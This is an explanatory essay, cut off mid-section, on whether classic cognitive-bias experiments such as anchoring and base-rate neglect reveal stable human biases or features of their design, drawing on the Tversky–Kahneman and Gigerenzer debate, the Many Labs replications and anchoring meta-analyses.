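# Do classic cognitive-bias experiments measure stable biases or features of their own design?

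## What a bias experiment claims, and four ways the claim can be true

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of people's judgements from some standard of correct judgement, such as a true value or a rule of probability. In anchoring, for example, people's estimates shift towards a number they have just considered. In base-rate neglect, people judge a case by its description and pay too little attention to how common such cases are. In a framing effect, a change of wording that does not seem to alter the facts changes what people choose. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) reports that Wikipedia lists about 175 biases, and that governments in Britain, the United States and elsewhere have come to use them to justify policies.

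Much of this goes back to the heuristics and biases research programme of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people estimate uncertain quantities using a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics. When people rely on representativeness, they judge how likely a shy, tidy man is to be a librarian by how closely he resembles their picture of one, and forget that there are far more farmers than librarians. When they rely on availability, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In adjustment from an anchor, they start from some number and usually don't move far enough away from it. Tversky and Kahneman thought these shortcuts useful most of the time, but each goes wrong in its own way, so a pattern of errors could be evidence of the shortcut behind it. Two later editors in the same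 tradition called biases "markers or signatures" of heuristics (quoted in Mugg and Khalidi, 2021, *Self-reflexive cognitive bias*).

### The parts of an experiment

In one demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending product and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320.

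Their explanation was that students multiply the first few numbers from left to right and then extrapolate. After three numbers, a student has reached 336 in the descending product but only 6 in the ascending one. If the student then adjusts upward too little, both estimates will be too low, and the ascending one will be lower.

Most bias experiments have the same four parts as this one: a text (here, the product and the instruction to estimate it), a feature that the experimenter manipulates (the order of the numbers), an answer, and a normative benchmark, which is the rule or true value against which the experimenter counts the answer as an error. The blackboard experiment has two benchmarks. One is the true product, which the ascending group's median missed by a factor of nearly 80. The other is consistency. Order cannot change a product, so the two groups' medians should agree, whatever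 they are. The five-second limit might excuse almost any underestimate, but it does not so easily excuse the gap between the groups.

Each student saw only one of the products, which makes this a between-subject design, in which the experimenter compares different people. In a within-subject design, every student would have estimated both products, and quite a few would presumably have noticed that the two were the same. The choice of design affects what the result means. Here the two groups' estimates were inconsistent with each other, but no individual student gave inconsistent answers.

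To compare gaps across experiments, researchers convert them into an effect size, written d or g. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary within each group. If one group averages 45, the other averages 25, and the standard deviation is 20, d is 1.

The elicitation format, or the form in which an experimenter asks for an answer, can matter as much as the text of the question. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, one group named a value that they thought had a 10% chance, or a 90% chance, of exceeding the truth. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds that each exceeded the truth. If the format had made no difference, the second group would have given odds of 9 to 1, but their median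 was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, since events they had put at 10% happened 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. Whether a study finds overconfidence or its opposite can therefore depend on which format it uses.

### Four claims under one name

Someone who says that the blackboard experiment demonstrates anchoring may be claiming any of four things:

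1. The effect recurs when other researchers run the same materials on new participants.
2. The effect recurs when the materials, the wording or the elicitation format change.
3. One process produces the effect wherever it appears.
4. A person, or some other system that makes judgements, carries the bias as a stable disposition, and knowing about it helps to predict errors in new cases.

Evidence that the claim is true in one of these ways doesn't settle whether it is true in the next. To illustrate availability, Tversky and Kahneman asked whether the letter r is more often the first letter of an English word or the third. Most people say the first, but r is more common in third place. The original study used five consonants, all of which, unlike most consonants, are more common in third place. Repeating it with those five letters could produce the same result every time and still show little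 about how people judge letters in general. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked about all the consonants, people's judgements followed the real frequencies fairly well, though they varied less than the frequencies did.

An effect that survives a change of materials may still have several causes. In Tversky and Kahneman's other anchoring experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. These participants were given an arbitrary starting number, whereas the students at the blackboard worked theirs out and had good reason to use it. Both results are called anchoring, but different processes may have produced them. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, complained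 that the programme's heuristics were so loosely specified that they "explain everything and nothing". A loose enough description of a process will fit nearly any result after the fact.

Stable disposition is the hardest of the four to establish, and a between-subject experiment with one answer per person cannot establish it. The gap between 512 and 2,250 might come from every student shifting somewhat, or from half of them shifting a great deal. The medians also don't show whether the students who made the largest errors would do so again with a different sum. The word "stable" is itself ambiguous. The economist Richard Thaler, whom Gigerenzer quotes, wrote in 1991 that mental illusions are the rule rather than the exception, which suggests that nearly everyone shares them, as with a visual illusion. Such a bias would predict the direction of anyone's error but would not distinguish one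 person from another. If the bias is instead a trait that some people have more of than others, the same people should score high on it from one question to the next. Gigerenzer's definition of a bias covers the average judgement "of a person or a group", and the two are easy to confuse.

### What participants take the question to mean

A participant has to work out what the experimenter wants before answering. The philosopher of language Paul Grice held that conversation depends on a tacit agreement that lets listeners assume speakers are trying to be truthful, clear, relevant and as informative as necessary. If a host tells a departing guest that it has started to rain, the guest takes this as an offer of an umbrella or advice to wait. Conversational inference is this step from a speaker's words to what the speaker must have meant by them. Hilton, in *The Social Context of Reasoning*, points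 out that this inference conflicts with a common assumption in judgement research that a rational participant should use only the information the task explicitly provides.

Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, applied the idea to one of Kahneman and Tversky's most famous tasks. They had told participants that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers (or the reverse), and asked how likely it was that a particular man, who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, was an engineer. Participants largely ignored these proportions. Schwarz pointed out that they had also been told that psychologists had written the sketches from interviews and tests, that a panel of experts had been highly accurate at the same task, and that participants would earn a bonus for coming close to the experts' answers. A cooperative listener could reasonably conclude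 that they were meant to use the sketch. Participants also can't easily check this conclusion, because an experimenter who follows a script will not explain what a question means.

Schwarz and three colleagues then ran a version with the low base rate of 30 engineers in 100. When a psychologist had supposedly written the sketch, participants put the chance that the man was an engineer at .76. When a computer had supposedly drawn the same sentences at random from a file on him, the estimate fell to .40. Conversational assumptions may not explain the whole drop, because randomly chosen sentences may also describe the man less well than a psychologist's summary, and a careful reader would trust them less. An answer above .30 is not necessarily a mistake either, since the mathematical puzzles in the sketch are some evidence that he is an engineer. Schwarz thought that the usual procedures lead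 researchers to overestimate how large and widespread the biases are, but he did not claim that conversation explains every bias.

### When an answer counts as an error

Whether .76 is an error depends on the benchmark, and psychologists have argued about benchmarks for decades, most sharply in Gigerenzer's exchange with Kahneman and Tversky from 1991 to 1996. In a 2018 article, Gigerenzer argues that the researchers themselves have a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic biases where there is only random error or no demonstrable error at all. He attributes this to forgetting that small samples behave differently from the long run, mistaking random error for systematic error, and assuming that two logically equivalent wordings must convey the same information.

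In his example for small samples, people are asked whether heads-heads-heads (HHH) or heads-heads-tails (HHT) is more likely, and most choose HHT. Textbooks call this an error because each string has a probability of one in eight. But in four tosses of a fair coin, HHT is more likely than HHH to appear at least once. Of the sixteen equally likely sequences, four contain HHT (HHTH, HHTT, HHHT and THHT) and three contain HHH (HHHH, HHHT and THHH).

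The reason is that HHH can overlap with itself. The sequence HHHH contains it twice, at tosses one to three and two to four. Both strings appear four times in total, but the appearances of HHH are concentrated in fewer sequences. The difference grows with longer strings and more tosses. In twenty tosses, the chance of seeing HHHH at least once is about 50%, compared with about 75% for HHHT.

So the popular intuition can be right, but only when the string is shorter than the run of tosses in which it might appear. Everyday experience of chance is mostly like that. Gigerenzer agrees that if there are exactly three tosses, the two strings are equally likely, and that someone who has just seen three heads and thinks tails is now due is committing the gambler's fallacy. We can't determine from the arithmetic whether participants had everyday experience in mind when a psychologist showed them two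 strings and asked which was likelier.

Other benchmarks are harder to dispute. The philosopher Peter Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, defends the rule that nobody should be more confident in two things together than in one of them alone. Suppose a woman is 60% confident that tomorrow will be both wet and windy, but only 50% confident that it will be wet. She should then be willing to buy, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is wet and windy, and to sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is wet. The two trades leave her 10 cents down. If the day is wet and windy, she collects a dollar on the first ticket and pays out a dollar on the second. If it is wet and still, she pays out a dollar and collects nothing, and if it is dry, neither ticket pays. She loses money whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets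 a Dutch book.

Vranas gives two more supporting arguments. Representation theorems show that people can be modelled as having degrees of confidence that obey the rules of probability if their preferences meet some simple conditions, such as preferring A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce also proved, under certain assumptions about how to measure accuracy, that any set of degrees of confidence that breaks those rules has an alternative that obeys them and is closer to the truth however the facts turn out.

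Gigerenzer asks whether incoherence actually harms anyone. He and two colleagues searched more than 100 studies of people with circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They found none showing that anyone could be made to lose money repeatedly because of such preferences, though he grants that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none. Vranas thinks that being open to bets that exploit incoherence is a defect even if nobody ever offers them. The two arguments apply to different uses of the word "bias". Vranas's reasoning seems enough to call an answer incoherent, but a government that wants to protect people from their incoherence also needs evidence of harm.

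But consistency does not cover every case. Tversky and Kahneman observed that a believer in the gambler's fallacy could have consistent probabilities that still clash with the ordinary belief that past coin tosses don't affect the next one. The benchmark in the engineer problem also rests on assumptions as well as logic, especially the assumption that someone really picked the sketch at random. Vranas agrees with Gigerenzer that psychologists have to check such assumptions problem by problem. But he disagrees about conversational norms, arguing that a participant's following them explains the answer without justifying it. This seems right if the participant understood the question and gave too much weight to a worthless sketch, but less so if the participant thought the question was asking something else, because the experimenter is then marking the answer to a different question.

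### Where researchers stand

Tversky and Kahneman saw biases as general features of intuitive thought. They reported that some of the errors persisted when participants earned money for accuracy, and that people with statistical training avoid the elementary mistakes but make similar ones when a problem is less transparent. They also called the heuristics "quite useful" in their 1974 article, which is milder than much of what followed.

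Gigerenzer and others who study what he calls ecological rationality hold that a shortcut is good or bad only relative to the environment where people use it. They argue that many biases appear because experimenters choose odd questions or remove the context. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) also blames the shift from long sessions in which people could learn from real random devices to short hypothetical problems on paper. He describes himself as a contestant in the debate rather than an observer.

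Several positions lie between the two camps. The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argued that the camps disagree much less than they suppose about how people behave, and that one describes pessimistically what the other describes optimistically. Gigerenzer replies that they missed the point, because the dispute is about what counts as good reasoning. Schwarz accepts that the effects exist but doubts their size. Mugg and Khalidi use "heuristic" for any mental shortcut and "bias" for a shortcut that misleads in the case at hand, so the same habit can be a bias in one case and good sense in another. On that usage, the habit might be entirely stable while the error depends on the task.

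Mugg and Khalidi also ask whether the people who study biases are subject to them. Tversky and Kahneman had already reported at least one such bias among experienced research psychologists, who still believed that even a small sample will closely resemble the population it comes from. The psychologists put too much faith in results from small samples and greatly overestimated how often such results would replicate.

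## What repeating the same experiment can and cannot show

Researchers usually check a surprising result with a direct replication, repeating the experiment with the same materials and procedure on new participants. A single replication is often inconclusive because measured effects vary by chance. In an experiment with 100 participants in two equal groups, the measured effect size d varies around its true value with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If one laboratory finds a d of 0.5 and another finds 0.1, the true effect may be weaker at the second laboratory, or the difference may be due to chance.

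In a multi-laboratory project, dozens of teams run the same procedure. The organisers can average the results and check whether they vary more than chance alone would make them. This extra variation, called heterogeneity, means that the true size of the effect differs from study to study.

In the Many Labs 1 project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tested 13 effects in one short browser-based session. The participants were 6,344 people in 36 samples, of which 25 were American and 27 took part in a laboratory rather than online. The effects included anchoring, the framing of a choice as gains or losses, and sunk costs (people say they are more likely to attend a football game in freezing weather if they paid for the ticket). Another was a version of the gambler's fallacy, in which people guess that a man has been rolling dice for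 longer if they imagine walking in as he rolls three sixes than if they imagine him rolling two sixes and a three. Ten of the 13 effects recurred clearly, including these four. One was weak, and two, both about the influence of pictures of flags or money on political attitudes, did not recur.

The size of a result could be predicted largely from which effect was being tested, and the sample it came from made surprisingly little difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect resemblance, the intraclass correlation was .75 for results on the same effect and .005 for results from the same sample.

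That might have been because the organisers had happened to choose effects that don't vary much. The follow-up, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), tested 28 findings, including some that psychologists expected to differ between places. It tested each finding in about half of its 125 samples, which included 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28 findings replicated, and the median d fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15. Eleven of the 28, mostly the larger effects, showed statistically significant heterogeneity between samples, but the standard deviation of the true effect across samples (τ) exceeded 0.20 for only one. Once again, the size of a result depended more on which effect was tested than on the sample or setting.

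Typically, about half of findings recur when experiments are repeated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a study in *Nature*, covers 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education. The replication teams used the original materials where these were relevant and available, and most had samples large enough to be nearly certain of detecting an effect of the original size. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% of the papers when each paper counts once. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because the teams replicated only positive results, which tend to include some inflated by chance. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions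 of success.

By comparison, the judgement effects in Many Labs 1 look robust, although its organisers chose some effects they already knew to be highly replicable.

### How much laboratories differ

Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, examined 13 projects, made up of the Many Labs projects and others of the same type. They found no significant heterogeneity in 48 of 68 meta-analyses, each combining all the laboratories' results for one outcome.

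This is weaker evidence of uniformity than it sounds. On average, the projects had only a 43% chance of detecting heterogeneity that was small by the usual convention, and about a 90% chance of detecting a medium amount. Also, if no effect varied, about 32 of the 68 heterogeneity estimates would have been above zero by chance, but 52 were. Some of the 48 effects probably differ a little from place to place.

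Larger effects also varied more between laboratories. Among the 43 effects measured as differences between averages, the correlation between the size of an effect and its τ was .77. The 22 whose average was indistinguishable from zero had a mean τ of 0.018. So when an effect fails to appear on average, differences between laboratories are unlikely to explain the failure. But the many null effects in these projects also lower the typical heterogeneity, which may therefore understate how much classic biases vary, since most of those are not null effects. Classic biases also differ in how much they vary. In Many Labs 1, results for the anchoring questions varied considerably between laboratories, while results for the gain-and-loss problem hardly varied.

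### What identical wording hides

Within each of the 68 meta-analyses, every laboratory used the same materials, apart from translation. To see why this matters, write the result of any one study as a sum:

observed effect = average effect + population part + design part + error

The average covers all the populations and all the reasonable designs that researchers might use to test the hypothesis. The population part is how far the result shifts from that average because of who the participants are, and the design part is how far it shifts because of the particular wording, scenario and response format. The error is chance variation from sampling.

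Suppose that the average effect is 0.20, and that researchers could use four wordings, whose design parts are +0.40, 0, −0.10 and −0.30. Suppose also that there are three laboratories, with population parts of +0.05, 0 and −0.05. If the samples are so large that error vanishes, the results are:

| | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Laboratory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Wording B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
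| Wording C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Wording D | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

If the original experimenter used wording A, a direct replication project fills in only the top row. Its organisers see three similar numbers and correctly conclude that the effect of wording A is about 0.60 and barely depends on the laboratory. They can't tell that 0.40 of it comes from the wording, because the row would be the same if the average effect were 0.60 and the design part zero, or if the average were zero and the design part 0.60. Adding another hundred laboratories would give them a more precise estimate of the sum but wouldn't help them separate its two parts.

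The table is too simple in one respect, because the same wording can have different effects in different places. Schwarz and Strack argued this in *Does Merely Going Through the Same Moves Make for a "Direct" Replication?*, a commentary on Many Labs 1. Their example was a 1983 experiment that Schwarz had helped design, in which Germans reported how much television they watched. Some chose from a scale that ended at "more than 2½" hours a day, and others from a scale that began at "up to 2½". People take the middle of such a scale to be normal, so those with the higher scale reported watching more. Two and a half hours was near the German average at the time, but by 2013 Americans watched more than five hours a day, so both scales were low for them.

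Klein and colleagues replied that most of their participants were students, who watch much less television than the average American, and that the effect was 0.51, almost exactly the original 0.50, and did not vary detectably between samples. Their argument seems stronger on this experiment. On the wider point they agreed with their critics, acknowledging that the project had tested "just a single operationalization" of each effect, or one way of turning the idea into a task.

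### Experiments that vary the design

To estimate how much of a result comes from the experiment's design, researchers have to keep the population fixed and change the materials. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, did this for five hypotheses about moral judgement, negotiation and implicit cognition. Fifteen research teams took part, with up to 13 writing materials for each hypothesis. The teams did not see one another's materials or the original experiment, and they did not know the direction of the original result, so they could not steer their designs towards it. The organisers then randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants, in two separate samples, to one team's version of each study.

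For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials gave statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis on which the teams agreed most, d ranged from −0.37 to +0.26. The combined results supported two of the hypotheses and not the other three. The teams' skill at designing experiments explained practically none of the variation in effects. Other scientists who compared several designs, seeing only the methods, materials and sample sizes, could partly predict which would give larger effects.

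In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked many more teams to design experiments on the same question, whether competition affects how morally people behave. They received 95 designs, selected 50 at random, and ran the 45 that the teams completed, with about 400 participants each and 18,123 in all. About half of the designs measured moral behaviour as refraining from cheating or deception, and most of the others measured it as giving money to charity or to another participant.

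Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average (d = −0.086), but the true effect varied across designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average. Of the 45 designs, seven showed a negative effect significant at the 5% level, two showed a positive one, and 36 showed neither. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition improves behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. A team that had run only one of these experiments could have published in good faith that competition worsens behaviour or that it improves it, depending on the design. Before the data came in, each team rated ten of the other designs for quality, but these ratings did not account for the differences in results.

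*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) compares these two projects with the multi-laboratory replications. Its measure, H, is the factor by which researchers must multiply a study's standard error (the typical size of its chance error) to allow for real differences between studies. An H of 1 means there are no such differences, and an H of 2 means they double the uncertainty.

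| What varied | Estimates | Median H | Median τ, in units of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 1.08 | 0.06 |
| Design | 11 | 3.36 | 0.23 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4.08 | not comparable |

The row for analysis comes from projects in which several analysts tested the same hypothesis on the same data. Those projects studied existing records, where analysts have many choices to make, more than in a simple two-group experiment on a bias.

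H rises with sample size even when the variation in true effects stays the same, so τ is the safer comparison. By that measure, true effects varied about four times as much between designs as between populations. Holzmeister and colleagues also calculate how an H of 2 would change the chance that a significant result from a single study reflects a true hypothesis. Suppose that 30% of tested hypotheses are true and that each study has a 90% chance of detecting a true effect. Without heterogeneity, 88.5% of significant results would reflect a true hypothesis. With an H of 2, the figure falls to 49.2%, where "true" now means true on average across designs. It falls because many individual designs would have real effects even when the average effect is zero, so about a third of studies of such an effect would find a significant result, instead of one in twenty.

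How far this applies to classic biases is uncertain. Ten of the 11 design estimates come from Landy and colleagues, who tested each of five hypotheses twice, and the other from Huber and colleagues. None of the six hypotheses is a standard test of anchoring, base-rate neglect or framing. The five that Landy and colleagues tested each rested on one unpublished study when the work began, whereas the classic effects have survived decades of use. The comparison may also understate how much results vary between populations, since most of the multi-laboratory samples were students in Western countries.

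Whether a new design reverses an effect also depends on the effect's average size. With a τ of 0.23, an effect that averages 0.3 across designs would reverse in about one design in ten, while an effect that averages 1 would almost never reverse. Many classic biases may be large enough that changing the design would rarely reverse them. Their measured size would still vary with the design, especially if large effects vary more between designs, as they do between laboratories.

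### Treating scenarios as a sample

Psychologists test many people so that they can generalise about people, but they take much less care over sampling the short scenarios, or vignettes, that they use. Monin and Oppenheimer made this complaint in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, even though their own dice experiment had just succeeded in 30 of the 36 samples in Many Labs 1. They pointed out that those samples established only that a man who throws three sixes seems to have been throwing for longer than a man who throws two sixes and a three. No laboratory had tried three threes, a lottery or a horse race. Nine of the other 12 effects in the project were also tested with a single vignette or set of materials.

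They had more confidence in another of their experiments, which one laboratory had run with 16 different situations. The effect was present overall, though it was stronger in some situations than in others and absent in a few.

Monin and Oppenheimer propose treating vignettes statistically as researchers already treat participants, as a sample from a larger collection. The arithmetic is much the same. Suppose the true effect varies between vignettes with a standard deviation of 0.2. An experiment with one vignette will then typically miss the average effect by about 0.2, even with a million participants. With 16 vignettes, the typical error is 0.2 divided by the square root of 16, or 0.05. Monin and Oppenheimer observe that researchers have had little incentive to do this, because someone who goes from one vignette to four still has too few for this kind of analysis and now has to explain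 to reviewers why the effect is stronger in some than in others.

The arithmetic works only if the vignettes resemble a random draw from the collection, and it isn't obvious how to make such a draw. In Tversky and Kahneman's letter task, adding a sixth consonant of the same kind as their five would have made the sample larger but not more representative. Sampling at random from the full list of consonants would solve that problem, but nobody has a list of all the situations in which a person might have to weigh a description against a base rate.

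Researchers' theories can also shape the scenarios they choose. Landy and colleagues note that psychologists who think moral judgement is intuitive tend to use simple, emotive scenarios, while those who think it rests on reasoning prefer complicated dilemmas. A large set of scenarios from either group would give a precise answer about the kind that group prefers. Having outside teams design the experiments without knowing the expected result, as Landy and colleagues did, reduces this problem. But it still yields an average over the experiments researchers happen to think of, which may be a poor guide to the situations people meet in life.

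An average can also hide the most informative part of the result. If the dice effect disappears in some situations, it would be useful to know what those situations have in common. Holzmeister and colleagues recommend fewer and much larger studies in which researchers systematically vary the plausible features of a design and commit to the plan in advance. For a bias experiment, those features would include the wording, the source of the information and the form of the answer, since the effect might depend on any of them.

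## Anchoring: which numbers move an estimate, and how

Researchers have tested anchoring with many kinds of number, question and response format, so it is a good case for studying how a large classic effect responds to changes in design. Most of these experiments derive from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. Participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then were told to reach their estimate by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel showed 10 and 45 when it showed 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

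The participants could see that the number came from a wheel, so they had little reason to think it was informative. But the instructions made the number their starting point, so the experiment doesn't show that people would start from such a number on their own.

### The anchoring index

*Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) proposed a way to measure how strongly an anchor moves an estimate. First, 53 students estimated 15 quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi, without an anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of this calibration group's estimates for each quantity became its low and high anchors, so the anchors were low or high by the students' standards but not absurd. Another 103 students then said whether each quantity was above or below one of the anchors, gave their own estimate and rated their confidence in it.

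The anchoring index compares how far the estimates moved with how far apart the anchors were:

index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index is the difference between the median estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. For the length of the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles and the median estimates were 300 and 1,500, so the index is 1,200 ÷ 1,930, or 0.62. The index averaged 0.49 across the 15 quantities. The same formula gives 0.36 for the wheel of fortune.

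The index measures inconsistency between groups, not accuracy. The Mississippi is about 2,320 miles long, and the median estimate in the calibration group was 800 miles, so the high anchor moved estimates closer to the true length.

Four of these quantities were in Many Labs 1, the project with 36 samples. For births per day in the United States, the anchors were 100 and 50,000, and the mean estimates were about 3,200 and 26,700. The index is 23,500 ÷ 49,900, or about 0.47. The original index uses medians instead of means, and a few extreme guesses hardly affect medians, so the two studies are only roughly comparable.

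| Quantity | Anchors | Original medians | Original index | Many Labs means | Many Labs index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births per day, US | 100; 50,000 | 1,000; 40,000 | 0.78 | 3,200; 26,700 | 0.47 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000; 5 million | 600,000; 5.05 million | 0.93 | 1.03 million; 3.00 million | 0.41 |
| Height of Everest (feet) | 2,000; 45,500 | 8,000; 42,550 | 0.79 | 11,800; 34,500 | 0.52 |
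| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500; 6,000 | 2,600; 4,000 | 0.31 | 2,850; 3,990 | 0.25 |

The index fell for all four quantities, yet *Investigating Variation in Replicability* lists anchoring among the effects that the original studies underestimated. Both can be true because a smaller shift can produce a larger effect size if people's answers are closer together. The two studies also calculated their effect sizes differently.

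A change in procedure may have contributed. Jacowitz and Kahneman asked whether Chicago had more or fewer than 5 million people. The Many Labs teams told participants that it had fewer than 5 million. Anyone who believed this could not give the original median answer, 5.05 million. Ruling out the highest answers narrows the spread.

The change also makes the result more puzzling. Taken literally, "more than 200,000" rules out only low answers and "fewer than 5 million" rules out only high ones. A participant who used nothing but these facts should, if anything, have given a higher estimate after the low anchor. Participants gave lower estimates instead, perhaps because they assumed that nobody would mention 200,000 unless Chicago's population were somewhere near it.

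### What fifty years of experiments add up to

Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, collected 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. The average g was 0.825 (g is d corrected for small samples). If estimates follow a bell curve, an average person in the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than about 80% of the low-anchor group. Schley and Weingarten found signs of extensive publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones, but the effect was still large after they corrected for it.

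The average has a narrow 95% confidence interval, from 0.765 to 0.884, but the true effect varies so much between studies that a new anchoring experiment may well fall outside it. I², the percentage of variation in observed results that comes from real differences between studies rather than chance, is about 94% for anchoring.

I² does not directly measure how large the real differences are, because it also rises when studies have more participants. If a typical study had 100 participants, and so a standard error of about 0.2, an I² of 94% would imply that true effects vary with a standard deviation of nearly 0.8. With 200 participants per study, that standard deviation would be about 0.55. In either case, true effects would vary more than twice as much as they did between designs in the Landy and Huber projects, and some anchoring experiments would have true effects near zero or reversed.

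Schley and Weingarten found that several features of an experiment go with a smaller effect, or none:

- The number is incidental, meaning that participants see it but nobody asks them to compare anything with it.
- The number is random.
- The anchor is on a different dimension from the estimate.
- Participants earn money for accuracy.
- The experimenter tries to counteract the bias.
- Participants learn whether the true value lies above or below the anchor.

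Evidence is especially poor for incidental anchors, which are numbers that happen to be in view when people make an estimate. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2008 that such numbers could influence estimates. In one experiment, people estimated what share of a phone's sales would come from a particular region, with the phone named either P17 or P97. Many Labs 2 repeated this with thousands of participants and found no effect. David Shanks and colleagues cast doubt on the original evidence in 2020 with a meta-analysis and new experiments, and Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reached the same conclusion in 2021.

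The best-known evidence for anchoring across dimensions comes from Oppenheimer and colleagues (2008). They reported that people who had just drawn long lines gave higher estimates than people who had drawn short ones, even of quantities other than length, and suggested that the lines prime a general sense of bigness or smallness. That would be a very broad kind of anchoring, but the average effect of such designs was weak in the meta-analysis, which is a reason against relying on this finding.

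However, researchers who pay for accuracy may also use different questions or participants, or less extreme anchors, so a smaller effect in their studies need not be due to the money. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* addressed this by varying many features within one preregistered experiment on 1,968 people, using only anchors supplied by the experimenter. The effect was larger with more extreme anchors and under cognitive load (having something else to think about at the same time). It was smaller when the anchors were less informative about the answer, when researchers tried to counteract the bias, and among people who felt they knew more about the topic.

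Incentives, by contrast, made little or no difference in the metastudy. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier paper that reported both projects, noted that this result conflicts with the meta-analysis. The two projects' results also differ on directional information, which was associated with smaller anchoring effects in the meta-analysis but had little or no effect in the metastudy.

The metastudy seems the better guide on both points, since it changed these features while keeping the rest of the task the same. Tversky and Kahneman's payments didn't reduce anchoring either, and Many Labs 1 found some of its largest effects even though it told participants whether the true value was above or below the anchor. But a small bonus for guessing the height of Everest is a limited test of incentives, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't do much to earn the money.

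### When the number is a price

Anchoring of prices raises a different problem, because there is no correct amount for someone to be willing to pay for a bottle of wine. Researchers can only check whether people's offers are consistent. If an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, it is hard to argue that their offers just reflect preferences they already had.

In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this on 55 MBA students in a class exercise. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes the exercise in detail. The students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They first said whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, so a student whose number ended in 37 considered a price of $37. They then stated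 the most they would pay.

The experimenters drew a price at random, and a student who had offered at least that much could buy at the drawn price. This rule rewards honest offers, because an inflated offer risks an unwanted purchase and a low one risks missing a bargain.

Students with higher social security digits offered considerably more, but their offers for different products were sensible relative to one another. Ariely and his colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that someone's valuations are arbitrary in their general level but orderly relative to each other.

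Replications have had mixed results. A Swedish team led by Oscar Bergman found the effect for five of six products among 116 undergraduates. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found it for none of the six products they tested among 78 American undergraduates. Fudenberg's team used computer-generated random numbers in place of social security digits, and recruited people for a laboratory session instead of running a class exercise.

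Yoon and colleagues tested which of these differences mattered. They varied the source of the number, the setting and the explanation given to participants. In another experiment, they gave each product its own anchor and asked some participants to recall what they had paid for similar things. The effect appeared throughout, and its size was near the middle of the earlier results. None of the procedural differences explained why those results had diverged.

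The anchors' position relative to the range of prices that people would offer anyway did matter. If almost nobody would pay more than $30 for a book, then $60 and $90 are both too much, and the difference between them has little effect. This need not contradict the metastudy's finding that extreme anchors have larger effects. Moving the anchors apart can increase the effect while they are still within the range of ordinary answers, but add little once they are outside it.

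Li, Maniadis and Sedikides later combined 53 studies of valuation. They correlated the anchor with the amount people said they would pay or accept, and found a moderate effect overall, smaller than in the early studies. The effect was stronger when the anchor was not random and in experiments outside a laboratory, and weaker when people were selling instead of buying and when the type of anchor did not suit the product.

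This agrees with Schley and Weingarten on random anchors but not with Yoon and colleagues, who found that computer-generated numbers worked about as well as social security digits. The digits may not be so different from random numbers. In two earlier experiments by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, only 34% and 15% of participants said they had considered the digits informative. It seems safe to say that anchors can influence prices, and that the effect in any particular market might range from none to large.

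### Why the size of the effect doesn't reveal its cause

Suppose that someone who would have guessed 800 miles for the Mississippi gives the anchor a weight of w:

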